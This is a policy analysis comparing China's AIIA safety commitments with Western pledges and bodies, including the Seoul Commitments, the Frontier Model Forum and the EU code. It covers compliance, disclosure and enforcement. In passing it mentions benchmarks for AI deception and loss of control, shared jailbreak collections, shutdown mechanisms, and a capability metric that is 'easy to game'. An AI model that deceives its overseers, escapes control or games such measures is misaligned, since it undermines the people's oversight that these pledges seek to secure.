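Much of this applies to the AIIA. Its Commitments require teams and procedures rather than a measured result, and its signatories describe their own progress. King and Lenox warn that membership can act as a smoke screen by making careful and careless companies look alike. CAICT's summaries of common practices have the same effect because they don't single out any company.

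The biggest difference is the role of the state. The American association had a long history of protecting its members from government regulation, while an academy under a ministry runs the AIIA. King and Lenox cite a case closer to the Chinese one, the American nuclear industry's safety institute, which twice passed its own findings on a member to the government regulator. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. CAICT could pass a bad test result to the CAC, which can keep a public chatbot off the market.

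The reasons for joining may differ too. Heavily polluting chemical companies had the most to gain from using membership as cover. A Chinese developer may sign because it is unwise to refuse an invitation from MIIT's academy, so its signature is weak evidence that it has something to hide. Researchers also can't repeat the study in China, because there is no public register of dangerous AI capabilities.

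King and Lenox concluded that a programme like this may need penalties from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier. The chemical association later moved some way in this direction. It replied in the Duke Chronicle (2002) that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme that third parties verified.

### When the regulator has already spoken

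The three Chinese cases suggest that companies keep a pact when a regulator has already shown what it will punish. The platforms made their promises days after a record fine for forced exclusivity, and the practice largely ended. The internet companies promised to censor while the government was making censorship compulsory. A ministry backed the carmakers' pact, but no regulator had threatened to punish discounts, and competition law gave the carmakers a good excuse to keep cutting prices.

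Three cases can't establish a rule, and the evidence on the 2002 pledge is limited. Even in 2021, the fine on Alibaba alone may have made companies comply. The written promises would then mainly have shown that each company had understood the warning. They could also save the authorities some enforcement costs, an argument KrASIA quoted at the time.

If the pattern holds for AI, signatories should keep pledges on illegal content and personal data more reliably than pledges on weapons or loss of control. In July 2026, Asia Society found that regulators still concentrated on information security and content. Regulators had not yet made tests for catastrophic risks compulsory, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. The safety measures developers took in autumn 2026 fit the pattern fairly well, since they coincided with official warnings about severe risks.

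### The case for pledges without penalties

Defenders of pledges can reply that punishment is only one way to change a company, an argument King and Lenox set out before testing it. Executives may feel embarrassed when their peers see that they have fallen behind. Staff may come to regard safety as a normal part of the job, and companies can copy methods that work. The chemical association held thousands of meetings a year partly for these purposes. An earlier study of 16 plants, which King and Lenox cite, found that Responsible Care most influenced companies that already had some environmental programme.

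Something similar could be happening inside Chinese AI companies. A safety engineer can cite the first promise of the Commitments when she asks for more staff, or borrow a method from CAICT's list of common practices. Outsiders would see little of this. DeepSeek, for example, has not published its tests for frontier risks, which reportedly covered self-replication and cyberattacks.

Companies could supply the evidence by disclosing how many people worked on safety before and after signing, which tests they had adopted from CAICT or another member, and whether a test had ever delayed a launch. Researchers could then compare the signatories with Moonshot AI and StepFun, which didn't sign, over the same period. The comparison would be rough because there are so few companies on either side and non-signatories can also read CAICT's list. Even if the signatories' safety teams grew no faster, the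 pledge could still have helped the whole industry, but to show that, researchers would need to trace a particular method from an alliance meeting or document into a company's testing procedure.

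## How bodies in other countries compare

AI companies outside China also join industry bodies and sign voluntary pledges, and outsiders have similar trouble telling whether they keep those pledges. The AIIA has no exact foreign counterpart, but four arrangements are close enough to compare: the Frontier Model Forum in the United States, the Partnership on AI, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign and which is backed by a regulator.

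### Founders, money and votes

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund it and members' representatives make up its board, so no university, charity or government has a vote. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told a US congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: the four founders plus Amazon and Meta.

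The Frontier Model Forum is small partly because it is hard to join. According to its *Membership* page, it asks companies to show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and to document their safety work. It counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. China Daily, summarising the International AI Safety Report 2026, put some Chinese models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so their developers could probably meet the technical condition. The Forum has no Chinese member.

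The Partnership on AI gives civil society much more representation. Large American technology companies founded it in 2016 and promised non-profit organisations and academics half the seats on its board. But Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020, saying it had not seen the partnership change the companies' attitudes.

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation is the closest to the AIIA in its ties to the state. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both promotes and regulates the country's digital industry, set it up in 2023 as a non-profit subsidiary. A small group of premier members, including Google, IBM and Microsoft, helps set its direction. The foundation's main product is open-source testing software, so an outsider with access to a model can repeat a company's test, which is impossible with CAICT's anonymous scores.

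The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the EU code, but independent experts chaired the work and wrote the text. About 1,000 participants commented, including developers, academics and civil society groups. The Commission and the member states approved the code in August 2025.

| | AIIA | Frontier Model Forum | Partnership on AI | AI Verify Foundation | EU code of practice |
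|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder and funding | State institutes, with the backing of four government bodies; full budget not public | AI companies; members' fees | Technology companies; corporate and charitable money | IMDA, a Singapore government agency | European Commission; public money |
| Who decides | CAICT runs the secretariat; state bodies held nearly half the vice-chairs in 2020 | Member companies | A board of companies and non-profits | IMDA and premier members | Independent experts drafted; Commission and member states approved |
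| Civil society | Concordia AI advises the safety committee | No seat on the board | Seats on the board | Members are mostly companies | Took part in drafting |
| What companies must publish | Safety measures and model limits, in no fixed form | No individual reports | Case studies, if they back its synthetic media framework | No individual reports | A summary of training data, under the AI Act |
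| Who checks | CAICT, without naming models | No outside inspector | No inspector | Companies themselves or testers they hire | The AI Office |
| On a breach | No penalty in the general pledges | No legal penalty; sharing is voluntary | No legal penalty | No legal penalty | Fines for breaching the AI Act |

### Publication, inspection and penalties

The EU code differs from the others because a law backs it. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act binds every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and companies can follow the code to show compliance until European standards are ready. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine these companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. This makes the code more like TC260's filing standard than an AIIA pledge, because a company that declines to follow it still has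 to satisfy the regulator.

The code is also much more specific than the AIIA's general pledges. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a company must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, and send an update every four weeks until the problem is resolved. It must then submit a final report within 60 days and keep the records for at least five years. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI had taken no public position by June 2026.

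Voluntary reporting can also work without anonymity. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which started its reporting scheme in February 2025, gives companies a long questionnaire on risk assessment, security and incidents, and the OECD publishes every answer in full. CAICT collected similar information from its signatories but published only anonymous summaries. Of the six Western companies in the institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had answered the G7's questionnaire, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had not. G7 leaders may be losing interest, since their statements at the Évian summit in June 2026 did not mention the process, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

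TikTok, which belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance, was among the first supporters of the Partnership on AI's 2023 framework for synthetic media. Supporters agreed to submit case studies, which the partnership published under the companies' names. Companies report on themselves in these studies and naturally choose flattering cases, but a reader can at least ask TikTok about its own.

The Frontier Model Forum is no more open than CAICT about what its members do. All the Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information: flaws that let people bypass a model's safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them improve their safeguards. The Future of Life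 Institute points out that the Forum doesn't disclose which companies shared what. The Forum has a good reason for secrecy, because a working jailbreak is useful to attackers, but it could publish how many reports members share and how many lead to a fix.

Sharing information with competitors is also different from reporting to a regulator. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) treats voluntary sharing, which can include informal briefings for governments, separately from formal incident reports. California law now requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and New York law requires them to do so within 72 hours. California also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which many of them had already promised to do voluntarily. There is no equally clear case of a voluntary AIIA pledge becoming law.

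A stricter American body may follow. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies took up an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted federal oversight. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they now plan to go ahead without it and hope to launch by early 2027.

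The missing oversight matters because most American brokers must belong to FINRA, which a government agency supervises. A broker that FINRA expels can lose its business, whereas an AI developer could leave a private standards body. The AIIA does have a ministry's backing, but its pledges contain nothing the ministry can enforce.

### The Seoul Commitments beside the Chinese ones

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, seven months before the AIIA's text. The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), opens with a list of good practices, followed by eight numbered commitments.

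| Subject | AIIA's 2024 Commitments | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Name a leader and form risk teams | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources (VI) |
| Testing | Have dedicated experts red-team models before release or update | Red-team inside and outside the company; assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training (I) |
| Limits | Set "realistic" risk baselines | Define thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples (II) |
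| Reducing risk | Set out how to identify and reduce risks | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds (III) |
| Crossing a limit | No promise | Follow a process set in advance and, in the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model (IV) |
| Security | Protect training data, customers' data and infrastructure | Protect unreleased model weights from outsiders and insiders |
| Open-source models | Take appropriate safety measures | No separate promise |
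| Transparency | Disclose governance measures, capabilities, uses and limits | Disclose these, how the company carries out its commitments and the role of outsiders (VII, VIII) |
| Research | Study frontier risks, including agents and robots; share findings | Study societal risks; keep improving risk assessment and safeguards (V) |
| Social benefit | Help with society's most pressing challenges | Help with the world's greatest challenges |
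| AI-generated content | No promise | Help users to recognise it |
| Deadline | None | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 |

The Chinese text most resembles the opening list of the Seoul text. Both include red-teaming, public information on what a model can and can't do, research on risks, and AI for social problems, sometimes in nearly the same words. Seoul's list closely follows promises that the White House had already obtained from American companies in July 2023. The new part of the Seoul text was its system of thresholds, and the AIIA's drafters adopted very little of it.

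Suppose a company decides that its models must not give a novice substantial help with making a dangerous virus. Under the Seoul Commitments, the company has to publish this limit, test how close its model comes to it, and add safeguards if necessary. If the safeguards don't reduce the risk enough, the company has promised not to release the model, and perhaps to stop developing it. A signatory of the Chinese pledge could adopt the same limit as its risk baseline, find that its model exceeds it, and release the model anyway without breaking the wording of the pledge.

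Chinese companies didn't promise to label AI-generated content, but this gap matters less because the law has required them to do so since September 2025. The AIIA's text is stronger on poisoned data, customers' files and open-source releases. Unlike the Seoul text, it also mentions agents, although the 2025 Framework later dropped the mention.

The Seoul Commitments also give companies a lot of discretion, and nobody has the power to punish a breach. Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its model has crossed them. It can keep commercially sensitive details private, and can change its approach if it publicly explains why. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer slightly behind its rivals could argue that none of its models qualifies.

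### Who has complied with Seoul

Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including one from China, Zhipu AI. More joined on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). MLex (2025) names them as Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. All three Chinese companies also signed the AIIA's 2024 Commitments.

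The easiest promise to check is the one to publish a safety framework. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of the results in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which stood as follows in December 2025:

| Signatories | Total | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside China | 17 | 12 | 2 (IBM, Samsung) | 3 (Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute) |
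| China | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 (01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI) |

The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Zhipu AI and Mistral still had not published a framework. An earlier table from the institute had credited Zhipu AI with one, so older reports may list the company as compliant. DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 is the Chinese document closest to what the Seoul Commitments require, although DeepSeek never signed them and has published only a summary of the policy.

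The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) described the implementation of published frameworks as mixed. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, and some had made a pause depend on what their competitors did. The Future of Life Institute also found that OpenAI's leaders could overrule the company's safety advisory group, and that it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes.

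The Seoul text allows companies to revise their methods. Making a pause depend on competitors is harder to reconcile with the text, because companies promised to withhold a model whose risks are too high regardless of what competitors do. A company may be right that stopping alone would only let a less careful developer take the lead, but this was equally true when it signed.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, so it is not a neutral observer. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own controls. But a missing framework is easy to verify whatever one thinks of the institute, and developing open-weight models doesn't exempt Mistral from its promise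 to publish one.

On this evidence, Western signatories clearly publish more, but it is less clear that they exercise more restraint. Outsiders could see that Anthropic had weakened its policy because the policy was public. They can't check Zhipu AI in the same way because it has published nothing to compare its conduct with.

### Convergence or political security

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment was among the first to argue that the similarity between the Seoul Commitments and the Chinese pledge mattered. In January 2025, he described a surprising consensus among leading Chinese and Western developers on the need for safeguards. He thought the shared promises and occasionally identical language showed that the Commitments had directly inspired the pledge. The organisers of the Commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so the companies' absence didn't necessarily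 mean they weren't interested.

Singer also saw a familiar pattern, in which China issues a domestic version of an idea before joining an international agreement. In October 2023, China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative, and two weeks later it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on AI risks from the first AI safety summit. He thought a domestic version can prepare the way because ideas need Chinese roots to gain lasting legitimacy in China. He conceded that the AIIA's text lacked Seoul's red lines, but hoped more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul Commitments in Paris.

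Alex Colville of the China Media Project replied that summer that this convergence was partly imagined. He acknowledged that some of the risks in Chinese documents match international concerns. But the CAC's filing standard puts violations of "core socialist values" first, and many of the pledge's signatories helped draft that standard. Colville concluded that when these companies promise "safety", they probably mean safety that is led by the party and prioritizes political security.

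He supported this with a set of sample test questions, partly written by a body that played a key role in drafting the standard. These treat advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible terrorism and extremism. Colville then asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's efforts instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some, but also recommended government-sponsored initiatives. When asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu AI's model denied that any such process existed.

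Colville's evidence is good on censorship but much weaker on severe risks. A model's refusal to discuss Uyghur culture doesn't show whether it would help someone make a nerve agent, and its developer could test for both. Singer's evidence has a similar limit, because companies can sign nearly identical pledges without doing the same work. Both could be right, since Singer was describing what companies had promised and Colville what the state makes them do.

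Singer's prediction came partly true almost at once, when MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul Commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba still hadn't signed by mid-2026. In October 2025, Zhipu AI's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. No corporate leader at the other eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had signed it. But Zhipu AI got an F for risk assessment in that index, so Zhang's concern hasn't yet led to much published testing.

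Observers at the same July 2026 conference disagreed about the state of thinking on AI safety in China. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing for Asia Society, reported that people close to China's regulators defined safety as security and information control and paid little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse. He also reported that loss of control was largely absent from the developers' priorities. His colleague Paul Triolo saw a major change in thinking since 2025, citing the Shanghai AI Laboratory's technical work and Xi Jinping's speech, which one leading safety researcher joked he could have written himself.

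In that speech, Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI campaigns for international limits on AI, so it had a reason to select encouraging statements. But TC260's third safety framework addressed loss of control in detail two months later, and CAICT had already added deception and loss of control to its benchmark. These documents are strong evidence that *anquan* covers more than politics.

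Colville still better describes what is compulsory. A chatbot developer has to pass the CAC's questions on political content before launch, while tests for weapons or loss-of-control risks remain largely voluntary. The clearest sign of the convergence Singer hoped for would be a filing standard that required a test for one of those dangers and set a pass mark. Western developers have meanwhile moved closer to the AIIA's position, in a way Singer probably didn't want, by weakening the promises to pause that had set them apart.

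### The Entity List and joint technical work

Signing the Seoul Commitments did not protect Zhipu AI from American sanctions. According to The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations*, the US government put the company on its Entity List for alleged military ties in January 2025, eight months after the summit. Zhipu AI denies the allegation. Exporters need a licence to supply American technology to companies on the list, and the government often refuses one. Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, 360 and 4Paradigm were already on it, so by early 2025 the list included at least seven of the 17 companies that first signed the AIIA's Commitments.

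BAAI, a Beijing research institute that belongs to CnAISDA, was also added to the US Entity List in March 2025. AI Frontiers points out that the list doesn't forbid non-commercial contact. But it says the list's limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI, and that a listing is sure to discourage people. For example, a test that shows how a model can be attacked is useful for safety, but a lawyer might also regard it as controlled technology.

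This would complicate any attempt by the Frontier Model Forum to work with Chinese developers. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, but has not named any. The sharing covers some information, such as offensive cyber capabilities, that American officials want to keep from China. An agreement limited to warnings about criminals who use several companies' models would probably be easier to defend in both Washington and Beijing.

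Chinese contacts told Asia Society that they most often asked for companies to be removed from American lists. Graylin suggested a conditional trial with a few companies, since the US could reverse it. Critics reply that delisting would give Chinese companies real capabilities in return for goodwill. Requiring Zhipu AI to publish a safety framework would be a sensible condition, because the company has already promised one.

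Cooperation on technical standards has held up better under these tensions. China and the United States both take part in the international committee on AI standards run by ISO and IEC, the two main global standards bodies. The American standards institute provides the committee's secretariat, and the committee first met in Beijing in 2018. Researchers also share tools. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used the British safety institute's Inspect software for its 2025 tests of frontier risks, which makes it easier for foreign researchers to compare the results with their own.

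Several people Graylin met supported, unprompted, an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A more modest proposal, from a session on cooperation, was to adopt common terms for incidents, a shared report format and mutual recognition of tests. Its precedent was the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies, while still adversaries, set rules to avoid collisions at sea. CAICT would be an obvious Chinese participant, but foreign testers would need more than its anonymous scores before they could recognise its results.

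### Separate forums for China and the West

The World AI Cooperation Organization is unlikely to bring the companies together soon. Companies are not members, and the announced programme contains no safety pledge for them. Twenty-nine governments signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. According to Asia Society, reported members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. The Shanghai-based organisation concentrates on training and infrastructure for developing countries, and Xi promised participants from those countries 5,000 training places over five years.

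The US government may deepen the division. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) relayed a Reuters report in August that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose between the American and Chinese sides in AI. A government that joined China's framework could then lose the chance to join the American one. Graylin thought China did intend to compete with the UN's work on AI, but that the new organisation's programme fitted the UN's plans well enough for other countries to engage with it.

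Western developers have their own meetings and pledges. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral to the G7 summit in June. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety in November and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text had no means of enforcement. Six days before Stanciuc's report appeared, Chinese companies had promised in Wuzhen to provide a circuit-breaker for agents. The two groups made similar promises in separate documents, and neither gave the other a way to check that it was keeping them.

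### OpenAI's proposal for limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a more demanding kind of agreement. The Next Web reported that they want AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to cooperate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

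An agreement on capability limits would need Chinese participation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that all these statements depended on developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to stop first. A developer that stopped at an agreed capability limit would also want proof that its foreign rivals had stopped.

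Perplexity would be easy to check for many Chinese models, because anyone can download their open weights and measure it. Models that companies keep for internal use would be much harder to check in either country.

The AIIA could bring most of the leading Chinese developers to a meeting, but it would be in a weaker position to ask them to agree on a binding limit. China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology unless they can show that an exemption applies, for instance because the agreement serves the public interest. American companies would have to consider US antitrust law. Chinese developers would probably want MIIT or the CAC to impose the limit, or at least approve it in writing, before they signed.
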